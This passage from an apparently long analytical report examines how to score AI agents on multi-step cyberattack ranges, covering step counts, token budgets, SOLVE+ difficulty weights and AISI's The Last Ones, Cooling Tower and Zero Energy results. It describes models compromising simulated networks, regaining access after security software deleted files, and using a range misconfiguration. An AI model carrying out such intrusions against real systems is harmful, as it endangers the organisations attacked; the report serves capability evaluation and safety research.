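| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% | 79% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% | 70% | 76% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between 24.5 and 47.0 per cent of the runs that took the first machine failed to take all three. A test of only the first machine would miss this substantial loss. But the first machine was still the biggest single obstacle for every model, because the conditional success rate was higher at each of the next two.

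The success rate among runs that reach a stage can rise from one stage to the next even if the later stages are no easier. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each stage on half the ranges and a 30 per cent chance on the other half. It will complete the first stage in 60 per cent of runs. Most of the runs that continue will be on the easier ranges, so the rate rises to 75 per cent at the second stage and 84 per cent at the third.

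The ranges also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because each attack route appears in four of them. Jiang and colleagues calculate the uncertainty from the 287 routes, which gives a cautious margin of 8 percentage points either way for each model's end-to-end success rate. Step counts have the same problem, since ten runs of a 32-step range are ten attempts at an attack, not 320 independent measurements.

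### Starting in the middle

A tester can learn more about the later stages by starting some runs there. For example, an agent could be given control of the first machine, so that the tester can see what it does inside the network even if it could not have broken in. Jiang and colleagues did not do such runs, but say they would be needed to tell whether agents fail later because the attacks are harder or because they lose track during a long operation.

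In the example with easy and hard ranges, starting runs at each stage would give a success rate of 60 per cent for every stage. Multiplying those rates would predict end-to-end success of about 22 per cent, but the true figure is about 38 per cent. The prediction is too low because an agent that succeeds at one stage is probably on an easy range and will do well at the next. So *q*ₖ is useful for finding out what an agent can do at a stage, but it is not a substitute for *p*ₖ.

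Starting midway also gives the agent information. A tester who hands over a login and control of a particular machine reveals that both are probably useful. An agent that reached the same point by itself might have found six logins with no sign of which one mattered, but it would also have seen more of the network and might have information that the tester forgot to include.

The information a model receives can have a large effect on its score. In RangeFactory's benchmark, Kimi K3 completed 15.4 per cent of the attacks when it received only the entry address and the objective. It completed 55.7 per cent when it also received the network layout, the services, their known weaknesses and any necessary logins. A tester who gives a model a detailed briefing at stage 3 could easily mistake the effect of the briefing for the model's skill at that stage.

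Cybench is an early example of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues divided its puzzles into subtasks, each with a question and an answer. In one puzzle, the first question asked which file contained the account details, and the last asked for the flag. They reported three scores:

- Unguided performance is the share of puzzles the model solves without any subtask questions.
- Subtask-guided performance is the share in which it finds the flag after going through the earlier questions.
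- Subtask performance is the share of questions it answers correctly, averaged over the puzzles.

GPT-4o answered four of the five questions in that puzzle correctly, for a subtask score of 4/5. It missed the second question, which asked for the file with a certain weakness. The third question included the file's name, so the model could continue as if it had found the weakness itself, and it eventually recovered the flag. Its score of 4/5 therefore doesn't mean that it got four-fifths of the way without help.

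| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

A different model leads on each score. The differences in the first two columns are small, since one puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points and each model had only one attempt. A model had 15 rounds for a whole puzzle without guidance but five rounds for each subtask with it, so a guided puzzle with five questions allowed up to 25 rounds. Readers therefore can't tell from the table how much of any benefit came from the questions and how much from the extra rounds.

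These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Frontier models have reportedly reached almost 100 per cent on Cybench, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models.

A range can avoid giving hints by checking progress silently. McFadyen and colleagues explain that when AISI ran The Last Ones, the model received feedback on whether it had completed the whole task but not on partial progress. Confirming each correct flag would have revealed to the agent that it was on the right route, which a real attacker often doesn't know.

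### Steps that are not equal

Counting steps gives every step the same value, and the result depends on how finely the tester divides the attack. Gioacchini and colleagues divided each of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks into 3 to 13 "command milestones" and grouped these into broader stages. The progress rate is the number of milestones the agent reached divided by the total.

One simple task has eight command milestones in six stages:

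| Stage | Command milestones |
|---|---|
| Target discovery | Find the machine; identify its service |
| Infiltration | Find a login; log in |
| Detection | Find the weakness |
| Exploitation | Become administrator |
| Flag capturing | Read the flag |
| Success | Submit the flag |

An agent that logs in and then gets stuck has reached half of the command milestones but only a third of the stages, and both are reasonable measures of its progress. Submitting the flag counts as much as becoming administrator, even though an agent that has read the flag only has to repeat it.

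A tester could give harder steps more weight, but then has to decide how hard each one is. SOLVE+ is Irregular's attempt to do this systematically. Before testing any model, the people who write a scenario score each step from 0 to 10 on five capabilities:

- finding unknown weaknesses
- turning weaknesses into working attacks
- gathering information
- avoiding detection
- deceiving people.

A sixth capability, planning and coordination, is scored once for the whole scenario. The scale is based on the level of human skill needed. A score below 4 means a newcomer to security research could usually do the work, and a score of 9 or more means it requires top experts.

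If *c*₁ to *c*₅ are the capability scores for a step, its difficulty is

*s* = ln(exp(*c*₁) + … + exp(*c*₅) − 4)

The hardest capability largely determines a step's overall score. A step that scores 3.0 for building an attack and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2 overall, while a step with two scores of 3.0 gets 3.7. Subtracting 4 ensures that the overall score is zero when all five capability scores are zero.

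For a scenario with *n* steps and a planning score *o*, the total is

*o* / 5 + ln(exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ) − (*n* − 1))

Ten steps that each score 3.0 therefore come to about 5.3 before planning is counted, which is in the range for an experienced researcher. Some increase makes sense because completing ten easy steps is harder than completing one, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the increase is the right size. Irregular describes dividing the planning score by 5 as its best current estimate.

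Irregular tried the system on a ten-step scenario that MITRE had based on APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, moving to a second machine, scored 3.4. The next step, collecting data there, scored 0.8. Every step was in the easy range, but the whole scenario scored 5.4, including 0.84 for planning.

SOLVE+ scores the difficulty of the scenario, not how well a model did. Irregular recommends showing the scores for individual steps, so readers can see which ones a model passed. A tester who wanted a weighted progress score would still have to choose how to turn the step scores into weights, and that choice could change which of two models looks better. Weighting steps in proportion to their scores would make the move to the second machine count about four times as much as the collection step. Weighting them by exp(*s*) − 1, their contribution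 to the sum in the formula, would make it count about 24 times as much.

The scores are also subjective, as Irregular acknowledges. To make them less so, it divides the six capabilities into 21 parts, describes what each score means and has a second person review the results. But a step that is hard for people may be easy for a model, or the reverse. SOLVE+ weights are therefore better for estimating how much a model would help a person than for predicting where the model will fail.

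### Alternative routes and skipped steps

A list of steps also implies a single route through the network. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* reports that six of 16 prototypes tracked progress within a task, and warns that milestones tend to represent an attack as a fixed sequence. The 11 milestones in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* allow some parallel paths. For example, an attacker can look for a route to another machine while trying to gain more control of the current one, and may find passwords at any point.

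When several routes lead to the same goal, the agent that has completed more steps is not always closer to it. Suppose one route to a database takes three steps and another takes five. An agent that has completed two steps of the short route has one left, while an agent that has completed three steps of the long route has two left. Counting completed steps would rank the second agent higher. Counting the fewest remaining steps would give the right order, provided the tester knew about both routes.

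Irregular uses attack trees for this purpose. They show the different ways to reach a goal and what each step requires. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests models at three levels:

| Level | What the model attempts | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One action | Whether the model can combine it with others |
| Path | One branch of the tree, with several steps | Whether the model would have chosen that branch |
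| Campaign | The full attack, with several possible branches | Which skill was missing, unless the tester examines the failure |

A model that does well on tasks but badly on paths probably has trouble combining tasks. If it does well on paths but badly in campaigns, it may be choosing the wrong branch or failing to recover from dead ends. Testing at all three levels gives the tester some of the benefits of starting the model partway through an attack, while still testing the complete attack.

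Irregular also records why runs fail, for example because the model chose the wrong branch or planned an action that was impossible in the current situation. It says its tools for measuring how errors build up over long runs are still coarse. The scenarios are private, so outsiders can't check whether the trees include all the routes a capable attacker might find.

Eventually an agent will find a route that is missing from the tree. For example, it might complete steps 1 to 4 of a ten-step attack, then find an unexpected shortcut and complete step 9. Counting consecutive steps gives a score of 4, counting completed steps gives 5, and the furthest step is 9. If the shortcut went through the simulated network, 9 best describes how far the agent got, but the agent hasn't shown that it can do steps 5 to 8. The tester should record those steps as skipped and leave them out of the success rates.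 If the agent instead reached step 9 through an accidental opening in the software that runs the range, the result belongs in a report about the test's security, and the tester has to close the opening and run the test again.

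## What step counts have shown about models since 2024

AISI has published step counts from two ranges. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company, involves about 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Its nine milestones run from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The other range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

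On both ranges, the model already has access to the network when a run begins. Neither range has active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. High scores are therefore evidence of how well models can attack small, poorly defended networks.

Linus Folkerts and colleagues reported the first results in March 2026, in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with different token budgets. A month later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* added two newer models and gave the number of runs used to calculate each average on The Last Ones.

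| Model | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 each | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 each | 5 each |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Mythos Preview (the two additions) | 10 each | 10 each |

With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Neither finished the attack, nor did any of the five models released between them. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded at least 85 failures and no difference between models released 18 months apart.

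The best single run by any of the seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that these steps would take an expert about 6 hours, or 43 per cent of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (AISI later raised the total to 20). On their original estimates, the completed steps would take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each, and the ten remaining steps about 48 minutes each.

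Models did much worse on Cooling Tower. The most recent ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run completed more than three. This was still an improvement on earlier models, which could not reliably complete any.

### What a larger token budget buys

Folkerts and colleagues found that progress was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of steps. The largest gain between 10 million and 100 million tokens was 59 per cent. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16, so it was probably the model with that gain. A rough formula for its average is

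mean steps ≈ 9.8 + 6 × log₁₀(tokens / 10 million)

Doubling the token budget adds about 1.8 steps, whether from 10 to 20 million tokens or from 50 to 100 million, so each extra step takes more tokens than the one before. If this pattern held beyond the tested range, Opus 4.6 would average 22 steps with a billion tokens and would need about 50 billion to average 32. A run with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85, so a run with 50 billion would cost more than $40,000.

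The formula probably does not hold that far, but it allows a rough comparison between larger budgets and better models. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. Switching to that model therefore raised the average about as much as giving Opus 4.6 ten times the budget would.

Raising the budget also takes no technical skill. Someone who spends $85 on Opus 4.6 could expect it to get about six steps further than it does in a test limited to 10 million tokens. AISI found a similar effect on its narrow tasks, which test particular hacking skills outside a range. Models solved about 8 per cent of those tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million.

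*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It tested ten agents on ten capture-the-flag tasks and found that higher token use did not reliably predict better results. But it compared token use across different models, and a weak model can use a lot of tokens without making progress. AISI instead gave the same model more tokens.

More tokens do not help every model. McFadyen and colleagues ran five models five times each on The Last Ones and measured how much progress each model was still making as it approached 100 million tokens. They took the gain over the last doubling of the token budget and scaled it to match a tenfold increase in budget. If the result was less than one percentage point, they counted the model as having plateaued.

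GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving. Sonnet 4.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview had reached a plateau, probably for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack. A finished run can't add more steps, so a high average can level off while a few unfinished runs remain stuck.

A model needs little progress to count as "still improving" in this analysis. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run during the last 50 million tokens works out at about two percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is enough. A plateau therefore means that none of the five runs completed another step in the second half of its token budget.

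### Complete attacks, ten runs at a time

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The first version AISI tested did so in three of ten runs.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps over ten runs is slightly misleading. The three complete attacks account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. That is only a little better than Opus 4.6's average of 16, although the comparison is biased against Mythos Preview because it excludes its three best runs. The improvement was uneven, and most runs did not get past whatever had stopped earlier models.

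AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten, making it the first model to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. The table adds exact 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show the range of success rates reasonably compatible with each result.

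| Model | Range | Complete attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

These intervals are very wide. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as three successes versus six would still appear about 37 per cent of the time. Even the difference between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about one time in five.

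Three complete attacks prove that the model can complete the range, which is all a tester needs to know for some purposes. But they are poor evidence of how often it would succeed, or of which model is better. More runs would narrow the intervals only for these two networks, and a model might do much better or worse on a third.

Step counts are probably better for comparing models, because they also use information from failed runs. AISI's charts show the average with the lowest and highest runs, but that range isn't a margin of error. It tends to get wider as the tester adds runs, while the uncertainty about the average gets smaller.

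AISI's results also show why it needed ranges. Its narrow tasks include six that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. These tasks could no longer distinguish the two models, but both models still failed to finish the range The Last Ones in some runs.

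By December 2026, two newer OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### What a stall can mean

The average curves also show roughly where models get stuck. Older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early in The Last Ones. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower in the sections that involve ordinary IT systems, which a final score of zero would not have shown. AISI therefore warned that its failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

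AISI points out that its curves don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long attack organised. Starting runs at the difficult step would help to separate the two causes.

The test's settings can also interfere with a model's progress. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) divides two attacks into nine and ten subtasks, and notes that a limit on the length of a single model call can cut an action short. This can happen while the run as a whole still has plenty of tokens left, so a tester who looked only at the total budget would miss the problem and might blame the model.

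### Open-weight models

AISI used The Last Ones to measure how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. The gap matters because developers can monitor and restrict a closed model but can't withdraw an open one after release. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro up to 100 million tokens per run and averaged the results of ten runs for each.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then stalled and ended up about as far along as Opus 4.5. If the range had ended at step 7, GLM-5.2 would have looked like the most efficient attacker AISI had tested.

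AISI also compared the models on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Open-weight model | Similar closed model on narrow tasks | Similar closed model on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

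Both open models were further behind on the range than on the narrow tasks, which suggests they are especially weak at long attacks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks, though it found broadly similar results on its other ranges. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

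For the cost of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times, which makes it more important to understand why a model stalls. Those 70 attempts could make up for much of the difference in ability if the runs fail at different steps by chance, but they would achieve very little if the runs all fail at the same step. The step counts of individual runs could distinguish these cases, but an average curve can't.

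### What models need to know after breaking in

The Last Ones is one network, so its results may depend on a few unusual steps. RangeFactory's benchmark has 1,148 networks with three machines to attack in each, and every model gets up to 300 turns and one hour per run. In the results described earlier, when the models were told which services and weaknesses to expect, between a quarter and a half of the runs that took the first machine failed to take all three.

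Jiang and colleagues also tested the models with less information. The table shows how often each one took all three machines.

| Model | Entry address and objective | Network layout added | Services, known weaknesses and logins added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

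A map of the network helped models a little, and details of its weaknesses helped them far more. End-to-end success is enough to show this, but it doesn't reveal whether the details helped models break in or continue afterwards. Jiang and colleagues collected a larger set of runs with Kimi K3 and recorded how many made partial progress, which makes it possible to calculate the effect on each stage.

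| Information given to Kimi K3 | Runs that took the first machine | Share of those that took all three |
|---|---|---|
| Entry address and objective | 46% | 33% |
| Network layout added | 53% | 38% |
| Services, known weaknesses and logins added | 74% | 76% |

The full briefing made Kimi K3 about 1.6 times as likely to take the first machine and, among the runs that took it, 2.3 times as likely to complete the attack. Part of the reason the briefing helped more after that point may be that it included logins, which the model would otherwise have had to find.

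Larger networks also made the attacks harder. Success fell by about 10 percentage points for every model between the smallest version of each route, with about 7 visible machines, and the largest, with about 50. That drop was a sixth of Kimi K3's success rate on the smallest version but a third of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

The time limit probably explains some of this drop. Runs were supposed to stop after an hour, and in the largest networks the median run took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 63.7 minutes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so at least half of these runs must have used all their time. Some of them might have succeeded with a longer limit, as AISI's results with larger token budgets suggest.

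### Breaking into websites and spreading through networks

AgentCyberRange tests two parts of an attack separately. In web exploitation, the agent receives the address of a real web application and looks for weaknesses it can use. This part covers 110 weaknesses across 15 applications. In post-exploitation, the agent tries to take over as many machines as possible in the eight ranges described earlier.

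Liu and colleagues tested six models, each with a coding agent, and ran every task three times. The agents could take up to 150 actions for web exploitation and 500 for post-exploitation, with a limit of two hours. The table shows the average success rates without hints.

| Model | Web exploitation | Post-exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
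| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The two columns come from separate tests, not from the first and second halves of the same attack. The tests have different targets and limits, and the ranges start with a break-in of their own. The web tasks also include 18 weaknesses that were not public knowledge. Every model has a higher rate in the second column, but this doesn't show that spreading through a network is easier than breaking into it.

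Comparing the models within each column is safer. GPT-5.5 was barely ahead of Opus 4.7 on web exploitation, but its success rate on post-exploitation was twice Opus 4.7's. A single combined score would not have shown this difference between the stages.

In many of the failed attempts, the agents might have been able to exploit a weakness but never reached it. On the web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the weaknesses two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 per cent of those six away. Telling the agents which pages were vulnerable raised success by up to 22 percentage points.

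On the ranges, agents spent many steps on machines with no useful weakness and were poor at searching a captured machine for information that would help with the next one. In one run, GPT-5.5 got through three separate parts of a network, partly by reusing credentials it had found. It failed to find the login for the last machine on the route, so the run would have scored zero on an end-to-end test.

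Agents sometimes adapted well to defences. When security software deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they also repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs. They would get full marks if scored only on how many machines they captured, even though a real security team might have noticed the attack within minutes.

Results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5's post-exploitation score rises from 31.7 to 43.9 per cent if a machine counts as captured when any of the three attempts captured it. By contrast, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* found little variation in pilot runs and settled on three repetitions for its capture-the-flag tasks. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that three attempts are too few for a range, though they may be enough for a short puzzle.

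### One critical asset or all of them

MHBench, the benchmark in *Incalmo*, measures progress by counting critical assets instead of steps. It has 40 networks, each with 2 to 48 assets. The attacker has to copy important data in ten of the networks and gain full control of key machines in the other 30.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 in two systems. In their own, also called Incalmo, the model chose high-level tasks such as scanning a network, and conventional software carried them out. In the comparison system, the model wrote its own commands. Each system had five attempts at every network, with a limit of 75 minutes.

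| Result | Incalmo system | Model writing its own commands |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| At least one asset in all five attempts | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| At least half of the assets | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All the assets | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The Incalmo system succeeded in 93 per cent or 23 per cent of the networks, depending on the definition of success. Even the lower figure is based on a lenient count, because the last two rows combine the assets captured across all five attempts, so a network could count as fully captured even if no single attempt captured everything in it.

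Both definitions are valid. A company that stores all its customer records in one database would care whether an intruder could reach the first asset, while one with 48 separate databases would want to know how many an intruder could reach. In some runs the model stopped after capturing one asset, even though it could have asked the system for further routes. This is different from being unable to continue, and clearer instructions might fix it.

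The three networks where the system captured nothing all required one scan from outside the network and another from inside. The model didn't seem to account for possible differences between the two results.

The comparison system failed in more basic ways. In tests with several models on a smaller set of networks, between 47 and 90 per cent of its tasks were irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out between 6 and 41 per cent incorrectly. When the researchers removed the high-level tasks from their own system, leaving 19 simpler actions, it captured nothing in ten networks with any of ten models. For these older models, how the model was connected to the range mattered more than which model was used.

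### Which findings needed the stages

End-to-end success alone is enough to show that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's ranges, and that more information and smaller networks help attackers. It also ranks the four models on RangeFactory's benchmark correctly, because their order is the same after one, two or three machines. It is a good way to compare models when they sometimes finish and there are hundreds of networks.

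Completion rates can't distinguish between models when none of them finishes. Until April 2026, the improvement from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones and the benefit of a larger token budget were visible only in step counts. AISI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models on that range also depends on step counts, because GLM-5.2's closest match, Opus 4.5, had never completed the attack.

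The step counts gave some warning that a model would finish a whole run, but they didn't predict when. In the hypothetical chain of 32 equally hard steps, an agent that averages 15.3 steps finishes 19 per cent of its runs. An agent with that success rate would fail ten runs in a row about 12 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps and finished none of its ten runs. The counts could not show whether it was unlucky or faced a step it almost never passed, so the next model might have needed either a small improvement or a large one to finish.

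Stage-by-stage data was most necessary for finding where attacks fail. Without it, Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower would have looked like a failure to attack industrial equipment, and nobody would have known that GLM-5.2 matched a much more expensive model for the first 11 steps. Step counts only showed researchers where to start reading, so they mostly explained these failures by reading what the agents did.

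## When step counts mislead or cannot be defined

A score of 16 out of 32 steps measures progress only because the range's builders planted the steps and know which weakness leads to which machine. But planting the steps makes the range less like a real target, because there is always a way through. In *CyberExplorer*, Rani, Shukla and colleagues (2026) object that existing tests of attacking agents set the goals in advance and score only success or failure. They put 40 vulnerable web services on one virtual machine and let the agent explore. Because people chose the services, a tester could still count how many the agent breaks into, in any order. Testers cannot make even that kind of count on AISI's hardest range.

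### A network with no planned route

The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route. The NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI therefore started testing without knowing whether the range had a solution.

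The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The agent starts on its own machine without any logins, and AISI tells it only the objective, which is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. To prove this, the agent must recover a secret belonging to the administrator's account there.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
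|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut one other GPT-6 Astra run short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months on the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

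The success rates do not distinguish the two Astra models, as their exact 95 per cent confidence intervals are 74 to 100 per cent and 72 to 100 per cent. But the older model took almost three times as long and cost two and a half times as much. Time and cost can replace a step count for models that always finish.

GPT-5.6 Sol never finished, and its score of zero does not show how far it got. On The Last Ones, step counts showed models improving long before any of them completed the attack. On Zero Energy, the success rate went from zero to 100 per cent between one model and the next, and that rate does not show how sudden the improvement was.

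AISI could define steps afterwards by reading the 23 successful runs and listing the points they all passed through. It could then check how many of them GPT-5.6 Sol reached. But the list would describe how two closely related models solved the range. A model from another company might take a different route and get almost no credit until it reached the objective.

### What the Zero Energy result covers

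Several of the test's conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The machines ran automated protection software, but no human or AI security team was there to respond to alarms. Help Net Security reports that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 on, and that AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

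The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent might improve the results. It is reasonable to call the findings a floor for Zero Energy, but they don't set a minimum for other networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

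A misconfiguration by the builders further complicates the result. It gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach, although they still had no logins. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise". The 23 successes are strong evidence of what the models can do from that position, but they don't show how often the models would have reached it from outside.

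On a range with a planned route, the mistake would probably have shown up in the scores, because agents would have reached the objective without completing the first few steps. Zero Energy had no list of steps, so its scores could not show that any had been skipped. AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly in the next version and to test agents separately from starting points outside and inside it. If models still succeed almost every time from inside, their success rate from outside will mostly measure how well they get into the network.

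### Partial credit without a route

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a way to give credit for partial progress even when nobody knows the route. Its challenges use real phones, databases, networks and other software, with no planted weaknesses. Irregular specifies the system, the objective and the agent's starting conditions, but the agent must find its own route. The agent passes only if it recovers a hidden string, which the system reveals once it reaches the objective.

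To detect progress short of that, Irregular plants markers, such as unique files, database entries and strings of text. In one type of challenge, the agent controls a web page open in a phone's browser. A browser has no legitimate way to detect the phone's other apps, so Irregular installs one with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has almost certainly obtained information that the browser should have blocked. This points to a previously unknown weakness, even if the agent never reaches the objective.

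Irregular can place this marker without knowing how the agent will get past the browser's limits, but it has to guess what the agent will find once it does. An agent that learned the phone's location instead of its list of apps would have made just as much progress without triggering the marker.

The example also depends on the model writing the name down. In a separate study, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote out its reasoning for the actions AISI was examining, and AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. A tester who relied on reasoning alone would tend to give such models too little credit. A marker that appears in a command or a machine's logs avoids this problem.

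After each run, Irregular gives separate credit for intermediate findings, such as identifying a promising part of the system to attack, discovering a real weakness, building a working component of an attack, or combining several steps without reaching the objective. Software confirms what it can, and experts interpret the rest. A scoring model helps them read the transcripts, using criteria based on a sample that experts have graded. Irregular checks the scoring model against the experts and still requires the hidden string as proof of success.

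This can distinguish failures that count equally in Zero Energy's pass rate, but requires more judgement than counting steps. One agent might discover a serious weakness and fail to exploit it, while another exploits a minor weakness that doesn't advance the attack. On a planned route, graders could compare the agents' positions to see which had got further. Without one, they have to decide for themselves, and may need to investigate an unfamiliar weakness to tell whether it is real.

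### A scale that moves

FrontierCyber has no steps to count, so it uses the difficulty of its challenges to express how much a model has achieved. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it and places the challenge in one of four bands. The estimate is based on how readable the code is, how closely security researchers have already examined it, what access the agent starts with, how many weaknesses it will probably have to combine, and how strong the defences are. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates for two models.

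| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success rates did not fall steadily from Easy to Elite, as they would have if the predictions were accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The bands are therefore rough measures of difficulty, at least for these models. The finding that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in three bands is more reliable than any claim about how difficult a task it can manage.

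Irregular expects errors of this kind, so it compares its predictions with the results and judges models on the whole set of challenges, not on any single one. But if it moved a challenge to a harder band because models had failed it, their failures would no longer be independent evidence that the band was too hard for them. Irregular could avoid this by using one group of models to adjust the bands and testing a different group.

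The difficulty of a challenge also changes over time. A software update may remove the only weakness an agent could have used, and a newly published weakness may make a hard challenge easy. Irregular therefore records the exact version of everything in a test, which it calls a snapshot. A snapshot alone is not enough to compare a model tested in June with one tested in September, because the public may have learned how to attack the old software in between. To measure a trend, a tester has to rerun the older models alongside each new one, which costs more and is possible only while the older models are available.

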